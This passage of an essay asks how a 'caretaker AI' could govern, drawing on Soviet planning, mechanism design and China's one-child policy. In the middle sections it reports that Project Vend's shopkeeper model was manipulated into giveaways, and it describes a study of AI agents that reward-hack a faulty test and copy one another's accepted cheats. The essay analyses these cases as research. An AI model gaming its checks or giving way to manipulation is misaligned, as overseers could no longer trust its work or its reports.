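The formula conflicts with the usual advice in cybernetics to correct quickly. If the ministry revises targets every month instead of every year, the discount rate per period falls to about 0.8 per cent, and the same 6-rouble bonus is worth about 5 kopecks. A caretaker AI that updated everyone's targets continuously would therefore give people even less reason to show what they can do. It could promise to leave a target alone for five years, but once it knew that the plant could make 120, it would also know who was going without the other 20, and its good intentions would make the promise hard to keep.

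*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the fact that a firm usually knows more about its own capacity than the planner does. The planner therefore has a reason to offer the firm a schedule of rewards instead of ordering an output. But the firm's choice from the schedule reveals its capacity, so the firm has to consider how the planner will use that information next year.

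The ratchet also operates under capitalism. Workers on piece rates have often limited their output because they expected the employer to cut the rate if they earned too much. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labour market competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers, probably because a worker who has shown how fast she is can take a better offer elsewhere. A Soviet factory couldn't switch ministries, and people under a single caretaker AI would have no other AI to switch to.

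### Targets met in form only

Managers could also meet a target in a way that defeated its purpose. In 1959 Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan measured chandeliers by weight. Window glass came out too thick when planners counted tonnes and too thin when they counted square metres.

In the best-known case, Alexei Larionov, the Party secretary of the Ryazan region, promised in 1959 to triple the region's meat deliveries within the year. Officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, took animals from peasants' private plots and bought meat in other regions. Ryazan delivered 150,000 tonnes, Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour, and the region pledged 180,000 tonnes for 1960. It delivered only about 30,000 because so much of the herd was gone. Larionov died that autumn, apparently by suicide.

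Officials in Uzbekistan later reported large amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it. An inspector could have exposed them by weighing the cotton. The meat from Ryazan did exist, so to find the problem there an inspector would have had to count the animals left alive or ask where the meat came from.

The historian Slava Gerovitch writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) that lower officials tried to present a rosy picture, so the leadership received masses of inaccurate information, while people exchanged accurate information locally, like forbidden books. One wrong coefficient can be enough to spoil a plan. Managers had reason to understate what they could make and overstate what they needed, so their errors didn't cancel out when planners added up more reports.

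### Kitov's letters and Glushkov's network

Computers seemed to offer ministries a way to rely less on managers' reports, by collecting data directly from the factory floor. In January 1959 Colonel Anatoly Kitov, the deputy director of a Defence Ministry computing centre, wrote to Khrushchev to propose replacing "manual and personal forms of management" with automated systems on a national network of computer centres. The leadership took some of his advice about developing computers but did not back the network (Kitov, Shilov and Silantiev, 2015, *Anatoly Kitov*).

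He wrote again that autumn, enclosing a detailed plan, now known as the Red Book, and strongly criticising his own ministry for being slow to adopt computers. Under the plan, military computer centres would have processed economic data in peacetime, when they had capacity to spare. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces did not want to mix military and civilian work. The leadership rejected the plan, the Party expelled him, and he lost first his post and then his place in the army.

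Kitov's friend Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, got much further. In January 1982, in the last weeks of his life, he dictated a vivid and one-sided account of the project to his daughter. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* reprints it. Glushkov recalls that in November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told him to start designing a computerised control system for the economy. Glushkov had permission to visit any minister and watch him make decisions. In 1963 he went to at least a hundred factories, mines and farms, and he believed he came to know the economy in more detail than anyone else.

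Glushkov's draft proposed about a hundred large computer centres in industrial cities and some 20,000 smaller ones in enterprises and ministries. Authorised users could call up data from anywhere in the network. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes a system in which the economy would still follow the state plan rather than a market, but computer models would make the decisions faster. Glushkov also wanted electronic money, but the president of the Academy of Sciences persuaded him to leave it out as too controversial.

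Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and told Kosygin that the project would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He expected it to pay for itself from the first five years and to return at least 100 billion roubles by the end, though these figures came from his own model. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017), which draws on Benjamin Peters's history of the network, gives the same cost but a schedule of thirty years, with some 300,000 operators. Under the existing system, three million officials were trying to keep track of the economy in 1960, and according to one forecast the work would need the entire working population within twenty years.

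The offices whose work the network would take over were among its main opponents. Vadim Starovsky, who ran the Central Statistical Department, argued that Lenin had founded the department and that it was doing its job well. In 1964 the government gave Glushkov's project to that same department to rework. Its staff spent two years counting the paper that passed through two remote regional offices and concluded that a computer there would need to do only 2,000 operations a second. A commission rejected the result, so the government passed the project to Gosplan, the state planning agency. Glushkov remembered that "everyone breathed a sigh of relief" at the decree Gosplan had drafted by 1968, which let each ministry build its own system on the theory that the systems would eventually merge.

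News of ARPANET, the American network that grew into the internet, revived the plan. Glushkov now also wanted a new state committee with authority over modernising government. He presented the plan to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. The country's two most powerful men were absent. Brezhnev was in Baku for an anniversary, and Kosygin, by now prime minister, was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral.

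Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, told the meeting about a poultry farm where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. He suggested automating all the country's poultry farms before thinking about a system for the whole state. The Politburo then adopted a counterproposal that reduced Glushkov's committee to a department of an existing one. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, conceded that "perhaps we are making a mistake". Two years later, Glushkov heard that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin the Party would use the new committee to check up on Kosygin's economic decisions.

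Glushkov says that the Politburo kept a network of computer centres but removed the economic models meant to run on it, whereas Reynolds says that the Politburo allowed computers at important sites but no links between them. In both accounts, the government could buy computers so long as they didn't change who made the decisions.

### What the ministries built

During the 1970s the Soviet Union installed many computerised management systems, known generally as ASU. The term covered everything from simple bookkeeping to data processing for the whole economy, according to a declassified CIA report. Gerovitch writes that the industrial ministries behaved like separate fiefdoms, each building a system incompatible with the others to avoid sharing information or power. Kitov made the same complaint to Gorbachev in October 1985, writing that scattered projects without effective coordination between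 ministries had disappointed everyone. A Party official replied by telephone that the Party had more important tasks.

Computers also let offices produce more paper. Gerovitch reports that about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or some 3,000 for every citizen. The increase is so steep that the two totals may not count the same things, but other evidence also suggests a heavy load of paperwork. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to get permission to make an ordinary flat iron.

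The failure of OGAS also has a technical explanation. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) reports that a census in January 1970 found about 5,500 computers working in the Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Glushkov's 20,000 small centres alone would have needed more than three times as many machines as the country had. Even with the Politburo's full support, he would probably have finished late and over budget, if he finished at all.

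The shortage explains why the network would have been slow to arrive, but not why the government paid for many separate systems that could not exchange data. The ministries' interests explain that better, and most accounts agree. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, Gosplan and the statistical office as the main opponents, and says that the two agencies feared losing influence. Some opponents had better motives. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* mentions liberals who resented the project as excessive central control, and Glushkov himself complained of economists who told Kosygin that economic reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree. Glushkov's explanations became less reliable over the years, and he came to suspect the CIA of turning the leadership against him.

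Peters concludes that the Soviet bureaucracy was more like an unregulated market, in which administrators competed for influence, than a single chain of command. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes Gerovitch's conclusion that the cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined". Glushkov needed approval from people whose power the network would reduce. Consumers would have benefited but had no vote in the matter, while the few dozen officials who stood to lose could each delay or alter the plan.

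Builders of a caretaker AI would face the same difficulty. Ministers could approve a system that advised them and refuse one that overruled them, or approve it only if it left their own departments alone. The resulting caretaker might have plenty of computing power but little authority over the people most in need of correction. AI is easier to introduce than OGAS in some respects, because an office can start using it without leaders first approving a 20-billion-rouble project, and a language model can translate between incompatible databases. But office-by-office adoption also left the Soviet ministries with systems that served each ministry separately, and translation doesn't help when an office refuses to hand over its data. A caretaker powerful enough to ignore the officials could get around their resistance, but this would remove one of the checks on its own mistakes.

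### Cheaper monitoring

A caretaker AI could check reports far better than Gosplan did. It could compare a farm's claimed harvest with satellite pictures, a factory's output with its electricity use, and a manager's letter with everything his suppliers wrote that month. Officials would find it hard to hide from such a system that reported cotton didn't exist, or that the number of cows had collapsed while meat deliveries tripled.

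Hidden capacity is harder to detect. A camera at the factory gate can count the 100 units that leave, but not the 20 more the plant could have made. The caretaker could estimate those by comparing similar plants. If it set each plant's target according to what the other plants produced, no manager would raise her own target by working harder, and the ratchet would disappear. This requires that the plants be alike and that managers not agree to limit output. It works badly for a plant with no equivalent, such as the only factory that makes a certain vaccine.

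People also adapt to what the caretaker measures. A manager who learns that it infers capacity from idle machines can keep them running slowly all day. Monitoring would still reduce the losses, perhaps by a great deal, but the caretaker would have to keep changing what it measured and subject honest managers to the same inspection as dishonest ones.

### Payment rules that reward the truth

A planner can try to reward honest reports instead of catching false ones, and Soviet planners introduced a scheme of this kind in 1971. The ministry suggested a target and the manager could propose a different one. Suppose she earns 2 roubles for each unit she adds to the target and 1 rouble for each unit she makes above the final target, and loses 3 roubles for each unit she falls short of it. The ministry suggests 100, and she knows that the plant can make 120. If she proposes 120 and delivers it, she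 earns 40 roubles. If she keeps the target at 100 and delivers 120, she earns 20. If she proposes 140, she earns 80 and loses 60, leaving 20. She does best by proposing the true figure, as long as she thinks only about this year. If the ministry will suggest 120 next year because of what she revealed, this ratchet again gives her a reason to understate what the plant can make.

In the early 1970s the economist Theodore Groves devised a more general rule for decisions that affect several parties. Suppose three towns must decide whether to build a shared bridge. After each town pays its share of the cost, A would gain 25, B would lose 10 and C would lose 5, for a combined gain of 10. If the planner simply adds up the gains and losses the towns report, A has a reason to exaggerate its gain, and B and C have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

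In the best-known version of the Groves mechanism, the planner still adds up the answers and builds if the total is positive, but any town whose answer changes the decision must pay the others' net loss from the change. Without A, the total would be −15 and there would be no bridge, so A pays 15. B and C pay nothing, because the bridge would go ahead without either one's answer. No town can gain by lying, whatever the others report. A's charge depends only on what B and C report, and if A claimed a gain of less than 15, it would lose a bridge worth 10 to it after the charge. B could block the bridge by claiming a loss of 40, but it would then have to pay 20 to avoid a loss of 10.

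The result depends on several conditions:

- The towns must be able to pay, and a rouble must be worth the same to each of them whatever the planner decides.
- They must not collude. If B and C both claim a loss of 40, they stop the bridge and neither pays anything, because either one's claim would have stopped it without the other's.
- The 15 that A pays has to go to somebody outside the group. If B and C received it according to their reports, they would have a new reason to distort them.
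- The planner must find the option with the highest total. If it settles for one that is nearly the best, a town may be able to gain by lying.
- It must not use the answers against the towns later.

The fourth condition makes computing more important than it was for planning alone. More computing power would help with that condition, but not with collusion or the planner's memory.

### Citizens who want something from the caretaker

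Most people would deal with a caretaker AI as applicants rather than factory managers. Suppose it has 1,000 hours of home help a week to share among 100 people, each of whom needs 12. If everyone is honest, it scales the claims down and each person gets 10. If half of them claim 18, the claims total 1,500 hours and the caretaker can meet two-thirds of each. Those who exaggerated get the full 12 hours they need, and the honest ones get 8. Next time the honest ones have a reason to claim 18 too. If they do, everyone gets 10 again, but the caretaker can no longer tell from the claims when somebody really needs 18.

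The Groves mechanism is a poor remedy here, because it would charge sick people whose claims change a decision, and 100 roubles means much more to a poor patient than to a rich one. The caretaker could check claims by watching people at home, which would probably work, but many of them would hate it. Recovery also creates a ratchet. A man who manages the stairs without help for the first time in a year may not want the caretaker to know, since he might lose his helper and be unable to get her back after a relapse. Applicants would also have AI systems to help them write convincing claims.

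These incentives come from scarcity, so people would lie less to a caretaker that could give everyone as much help as they asked for. Goertzel's AI Nanny is supposed to end the scarcity of food and housing, and people would then have no reason to exaggerate how hungry they are. They would still compete for whatever remained scarce, such as a particular doctor or a house by the sea.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

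Anthropic has tested how an AI manager handles people who want things from it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

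Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked Claudius into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Claudius also made mistakes without being pressured. When one customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost 15, it said only that it would bear the request in mind.

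Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic mostly credited such procedures and remarked that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy.

The company also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Staff also kept finding new weaknesses. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name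 for the boss. Claudius then announced that a colleague called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

The customers were playing, and the models were much less capable than those of late 2026, so the particular blunders are poor evidence of what an AI manager would do now. Anthropic's suspected cause is more relevant. It thinks many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A caretaker AI that cares about people would have the same weakness unless its builders also taught it when to refuse. Its kindness could also lead firms to expect a rescue, which would give them less reason to control their costs.

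### When the officials are AI agents

A caretaker might replace stubborn ministries and fearful managers with AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. These agents would have no careers to protect or bonuses to lose. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether such agents pick up bad habits from each other. The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it takes part in.

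Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to try to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed, or reported the bad test. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. Like the heavy chandeliers, this code satisfied the measure but defeated its purpose.

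In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the rise to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who later saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

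Labelling a cheat as rejected only partly deterred copying. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, which fits the finding that copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why so many copied cheats they knew had been rejected. Both probably contribute. Larionov's medal could have had both effects on other regional secretaries, who learned from it how to triple their deliveries and that Moscow would approve.

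Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nobody's work carried a label. Over the next three rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent when Vaid's planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. In a separate experiment with teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about a cheat that the system had already accepted. A whistleblower in such an organisation would have to speak up before the centre approved the work.

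These results may not generalise far. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

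The result for Opus 5.5 suggests that builders can train agents to resist this kind of pressure, so a caretaker made of many agents need not end up with officials like Gosplan's. But the builders would have to test the agents in groups, because a model that almost never cheats alone may cheat nearly every time after seeing another agent get away with it. They would also need a better check than the one the agents can see. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which a programmer can write because she knows what the code is supposed to do. A caretaker that judged its district offices by waiting times or birth rates would need a second measure of whether the people there were better off, and would have to keep that measure secret from the offices.

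## Turning human welfare into a target: China's one-child policy

Before a caretaker can measure whether people are better off, somebody has to define "better off" as a number. In the late 1970s China's leaders chose income per person, which a country can raise by producing more or by having fewer people to share what it produces. A group of missile engineers offered to calculate how large the population should be. Less than a year after they first presented their results, the government made one child per couple official policy.

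### Births as a control problem

Song Jian had studied in Moscow and specialised in control theory, the mathematics of adjusting a system over time so that it reaches a goal. He applied it to guiding missiles. At a 1978 congress in Helsinki, he learned that some European researchers were applying it to populations (Bacaër, 2011, *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics*). They were responding to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to argue that the world economy was heading for collapse. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* describes one paper that may have inspired Song, in which the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder and a co-author looked for the birth rate that would most quickly "steer" a population from one age profile to another.

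Back in China, Song and his colleagues Yu Jingyuan and Li Guangyuan built a model that works in yearly steps:

1. It starts with the number of people of each age in 1978.
2. It subtracts the deaths expected at each age and makes the survivors a year older.
3. It adds the year's births, calculated from the number of women of each age.
4. It repeats these steps for a hundred years.

The formula for births is

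births = b × f × (sum over all ages of h × P)

P is the number of people of a given age, and f is the share of them who are female, which the team put at 0.487. The share of her children that a woman has at that age is h. The total fertility rate, b, is the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current rates. Suppose there are 20 million people aged 25, and women have a tenth of their children at that age. The 9.74 million women among them would have 2.24 million babies that year if b were 2.3, and 0.97 million if b were 1.

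The team treated b as the control variable, the one quantity that the government could adjust, and took death rates and the ages of mothers from surveys. A population eventually grows if b stays above a critical value and shrinks if it stays below. Bacaër gives this value as 2.19 for China, so at one child per woman each generation would be 46 per cent as large as the one before. In the abstract of its own paper, *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women*, the team gives 2.17 and says that the formula ends years of guesswork by demographers and could help the United Nations set population policy for the world.

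Starting from 980 million people in 1980, the model gave these results:

| Children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (the rate in 1975) | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2.3 (the rate in 1978) | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | peak of 1.05 billion around 2000, back to the 1978 level by 2025 |

The arithmetic was sound, but each row holds fertility constant for a century. By the team's own figures, fertility had just fallen from 3.0 to 2.3 in three years, so the most alarming row used an outdated rate.

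According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015), the team also calculated that China's ideal population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less. This figure made the one-child policy almost unavoidable, because only a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than to two would bring the population near it in time. But the figure was much less certain than the projections. China was already farming almost all its suitable land, but the number of people that land could feed in 2080 would depend on harvests and diets at that time. If it could feed 700 million people well in 1980 and yields rose by 1 per cent a year, it could feed 1.9 billion equally well in 2080. The ideal also depends on how well people ought to live and whether a larger population is good in itself, and control theory offers no way to decide either question. Bacaër likewise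 remarks, about the government's target, that mathematics cannot determine whether an objective is appropriate.

### How the projections became policy

Li presented the results at a symposium in Chengdu in December 1979. The team sent its article to Qian Xuesen, the country's most prominent scientist, who recommended it to the head of the birth planning administration. In February 1980 the leadership set a target of 1.2 billion people for the year 2000. The *People's Daily* printed the projections in March, and the one-child policy became official in September.

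The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh thinks the prestige of defence science made this possible. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song boldly and arbitrarily adapted the Club of Rome's work and persuaded the leaders that one child for all was the only way out. Qian, whom Mao had trusted as a science adviser, had also helped Song rise to an influential post, according to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (Science, 2010). Few people could check Song's results, because hardly anybody outside the military had a computer. In a 1995 article that the think tank AIER quotes, Song wrote that the projections had "shocked the scientific circles and politicians".

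Other scholars give Song a smaller role. Whyte and his co-authors point out that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, because they urgently wanted income per person to grow faster. The archived article *One-child policy* lists several scholars who deny that Song was the policy's architect, among them Liang Zhongtang, who attended the discussions in Chengdu. The dates support their view that the idea didn't start with Song, and Song had an obvious interest in claiming credit. But Greenhalgh's account can still hold if the idea came from someone else, because leaders who already favoured a strict limit could now present it as a scientific necessity, which made it harder for anyone to argue for a milder one.

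Some social scientists proposed a milder policy, in which the government would require a minimum interval between births instead of limiting their number. Dessalles and Chou (2020), in *Population dynamics and control with imposed interbirth refractory periods*, added such an interval to Song's model and found that anything over about 20 months would eventually make the population shrink. This is probably too optimistic, because they used birth rates from around 1980, when the government was already pressing couples to wait four years between children, so those rates may include part of the effect. The population shrank more slowly when they assumed that women would hurry to have another child as soon as the interval ended. They note that Song's model also left out people's reactions and the difficulty of enforcement.

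### Fertility before 1980 and the 400 million births

By the estimates that Whyte and colleagues use, China's fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, before the one-child policy began. This was at least 70 per cent of the whole decline between 1970 and the time they wrote. During the 1970s, under a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", officials enforced late marriage, four-year gaps between births, and a maximum of two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles, and some factories had quotas for babies as well as for goods. This record contradicts *Ending an Era of Population Control in China* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016), which takes the early fall in fertility as a sign that compliance was largely voluntary.

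Fertility went up and down for most of the 1980s, partly because officials concentrated on the number of children and neglected the "later" part of the old campaign, while a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

The Chinese government nevertheless credited the policy with preventing 400 million births. The figure comes from a study that the birth planning commission sponsored in the 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and actual births, 338 million, as births prevented. Officials later raised this to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, so that the one-child policy also got credit for the earlier campaign.

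Whyte and his co-authors compared the line with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory birth control. By 1998 those countries averaged 22 births per thousand people, compared with 28.4 on the extended line and 15.6 in China. By this comparison, half of the reduction credited to the birth limits that year would have happened anyway, and China's economy grew much faster than theirs, which would have reduced births further. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has defended an estimate of several hundred million for all the birth limits since 1970, and Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) replied to him. Their dispute concerns the whole period, so even a large total would not show how much the stricter rule of 1980 added.

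### Costs that the objective left out

In 1983 officials decided to sterilise one partner in every couple with two children and to end every unauthorised pregnancy. Doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions that year, and inserted 17.8 million contraceptive coils. Nobody knows how many of these people would have chosen the procedures freely. In the model, b falls by the same amount whether a couple decides against a birth or officials prevent it by force.

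The model also treated the female share of births as a constant, although the policy helped change it. Many couples who could have only one child wanted a son, and ultrasound let them abort a girl. *Re-examination of son-preference based on attitude structure theory* reports an average of 114.69 boys for every 100 girls born between 1980 and 2013. The usual figure is 103 to 107, so 23 to 35 million girls were missing. Some may have been alive but unregistered, since parents had reason to hide a forbidden birth. The policy also wasn't the only cause, since *How does the two-child policy affect the sex ratio at birth* lists other countries with too many boys, including India and Vietnam.

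Putting the new ratio into Song's formula lowers f from 0.487 to 0.466 and raises the critical fertility rate from 2.19 to about 2.29. Dessalles and Chou observe that the shortage of girls hardly affects the model's predictions. They are right, but this also means that a planner who watched only the population total would barely have noticed that millions of girls were missing.

The model follows every age group, so it could have forecast ageing, but the policy made the age structure look better for decades before making it worse. According to Scientific American, China had 68 dependants (children and people over 64) for every 100 people of working age in 1980. By 2020 it had only 44, because there were fewer children. Planners who used this ratio to correct the policy would have thought it was working for forty years. The magazine calculates that the ratio could reach 89 per 100 around 2085,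 as the large generations born before the policy's effects took hold, and those that followed them, grow old with fewer workers to support them.

### Twenty-five years to change course

From 1984 the government made an exception that let most rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. Fertility fell below the replacement level around 1990, which meant the population would eventually shrink if nothing changed. But the government waited until 2013 to let couples have two children if either partner was an only child, and it extended this to all couples from January 2016. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, judge that the change came at least a decade too late. By then the policy had lasted longer than its creators expected, according to Brookings' *Population, Policy, and Politics*.

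The way officials enforced the policy made the evidence against it harder to interpret. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed his birth target could lose a promotion even if the local economy did well. This gave him a reason to hide births, so when reported fertility fell, the government couldn't easily tell whether women were having fewer children or officials were reporting fewer. The main figure for the policy's benefits came from the commission that ran it. Yicheng county in Shanxi province had a two-child rule for most of these years, which gave the government a comparison, but one county's results had little effect on national policy.

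The correction came late and did not work. Births rose to 18.5 million in 2016 but fell to 15.2 million by 2018. In Song's model, a government can raise the fertility rate as easily as lower it, but officials who can stop a couple from having a child have no comparable way to make them have one. According to *The Middling Kingdom* (Wang, 2024), the United Nations now projects a population of 633 million in 2100, down from its projection of 771 million two years earlier. China's population may therefore reach Song's ideal a little late, long after the government stopped wanting it to fall, and then keep shrinking.

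### Giving weights to different goods

A caretaker AI would probably have predicted the missing girls and the ageing population. Including them in its objective function would still require deciding how much each one matters. Suppose a strict birth limit would raise income per person by 8 per cent and require 50 million forced operations, while a milder one would raise it by 6 per cent and require 10 million. A planner who chooses the strict limit accepts 40 million more forced operations for 2 more percentage points of income growth, or 20 million per point. Better forecasts would make these numbers more accurate, but they could not determine whether the exchange is worth making.

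Leaving a good out of the objective gives it a weight of zero, so the system will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the objective includes. A more capable system makes this worse because it finds more ways to make such trades. A builder could forbid forced operations outright, which would have prevented the worst abuses of 1983. But the builder can't turn every good into an absolute rule, because a country has to accept some ageing, some poverty and some limits on what people may do.

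The planner can at least find out how much the weights matter, as Fernández Salguero did when he scored his simulated economies under 25 random sets of weights. If one option does best under nearly any weights people would defend, they don't have to agree on the exact ones. A two-child rule with longer intervals between births might have passed this test against the one-child rule. Whyte and his co-authors cite research suggesting that it could have brought fertility down to about replacement level with far less suffering. The test is less useful when each option is better at something important, such as a choice between higher pensions now and lower taxes for the people who will pay them.

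### Learning the goal from choices

A caretaker could instead try to infer the weights from what people choose. In one form of this, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, a program estimates the values that would best explain people's behaviour, on the assumption that they tend to choose what they value more. Suppose that 30 per cent of couples have a second child without any payment, and 50 per cent do if the state offers 100,000 yuan. The couple in the middle is then indifferent between having the child with the payment and having no second child, so the child's net cost to them, counting everything they care about, is 100,000 yuan.

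This gives the caretaker an exchange rate, but the rate depends on circumstances. If flats became cheaper, the same couple might want the child without payment. A rich couple may also refuse the money because it means less to them, not because they want a child less. In 2018 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more basic limit, that the same behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how the person makes mistakes. They also proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to pick out the right combination, so a program needs a further assumption about when people choose badly.

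China's births after 2016 show how much can depend on why people make the choices they do. Perhaps most couples wanted only one child. Perhaps they wanted two but could not afford them. Or perhaps they had grown up in a country where one child was normal and never seriously considered a second. A caretaker that accepted the first explanation would do nothing, and one that accepted the second would build cheaper housing. If the third is right, the state's own policy had shaped the preferences that the caretaker was now trying to serve. A caretaker with enough influence could always raise its score by getting people to want whatever is easiest to provide. Asking people would help to separate the explanations, though they may not know the answer either.

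### Letting people vote on the goal

In 2022 the AI company DeepMind published an experiment called Democratic AI, in which a program learned a policy from votes. Four players received unequal numbers of coins, and each decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution scheme divided it among the players. If the scheme splits the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin adds 1.6 coins to the fund but gets back only 0.4, so selfish players contribute nothing. If it gives each player 1.6 times what they put in, everyone has a reason to contribute, but the initial inequality remains.

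The researchers first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A second program then tested redistribution schemes on these simulated players and learned which ones won the most votes. Finally, new human players tried the program's scheme alongside schemes that people had designed, and the program's scheme won a majority of their votes. It rewarded players largely for the share of their own coins that they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well, and it returned very little to players who kept most of their coins.

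The program therefore found a compromise between equality and reward for effort without anyone specifying how much weight to give each. But the researchers had already settled much of what is difficult in politics by deciding who could vote and which schemes to compare, and by measuring every outcome in coins. Players also tried both schemes before voting, whereas nobody in 1980 could try forty years of the one-child policy before deciding. The researchers warned that a system designed to win votes may serve a majority at the expense of a minority, and they did not present their method as a way for AI to govern.

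Votes on several goals may not even produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of voters are parents, who want money to go first to schools, then hospitals, then pensions. Another third are ill and rank hospitals first, then pensions, then schools. The rest are retired and rank pensions first, then schools, then hospitals. Schools then beat hospitals, hospitals beat pensions, and pensions beat schools, each by two to one. A caretaker that puts two of these goals to a vote, and then puts the winner against the third, can get any result it likes by choosing which pair comes first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options always satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

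Some of DeepMind's later work helps people agree instead of counting their votes. Its Habermas Machine, published in 2024, uses a small group's opinions on a political question to draft several group statements. It predicts how each member would rank them, combines the rankings to select one, and revises it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views were closer afterwards. This could help a caretaker find out which compromises people would accept, though a statement that everyone can sign may be too vague to serve as an objective function.

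In 2025 members of the Democratic AI team published a related experiment in which players shared a resource that could run out. They trained the program to maximise the players' total earnings rather than their votes. It learned to be more generous when the resource was plentiful and to give less, for a while, to players who had kept too much. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar but simpler scheme that players could understand, and the players preferred it. They evidently cared about something besides their earnings, which the program had not been trained to provide.

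The voters in these experiments were the people who lived with the results, but a population policy also affects people born after the government adopts it. In 2085, China may have 89 dependants for every 100 workers. Everyone of working age then will have been born after the one-child policy ended, so even a perfectly fair vote in 1980 would have left them out.

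## When a caretaker may overrule a person's choice

Many of a caretaker AI's decisions would concern an adult who has said what she wants, unlike a population target, which affects people not yet born. She may want to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, stop taking her medicine or put her savings into her brother's restaurant. If the caretaker foresees that she will regret her choice, its concern for her gives it a reason to stop her.

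### What counts as paternalism

Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, which the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin wrote, defines it by three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

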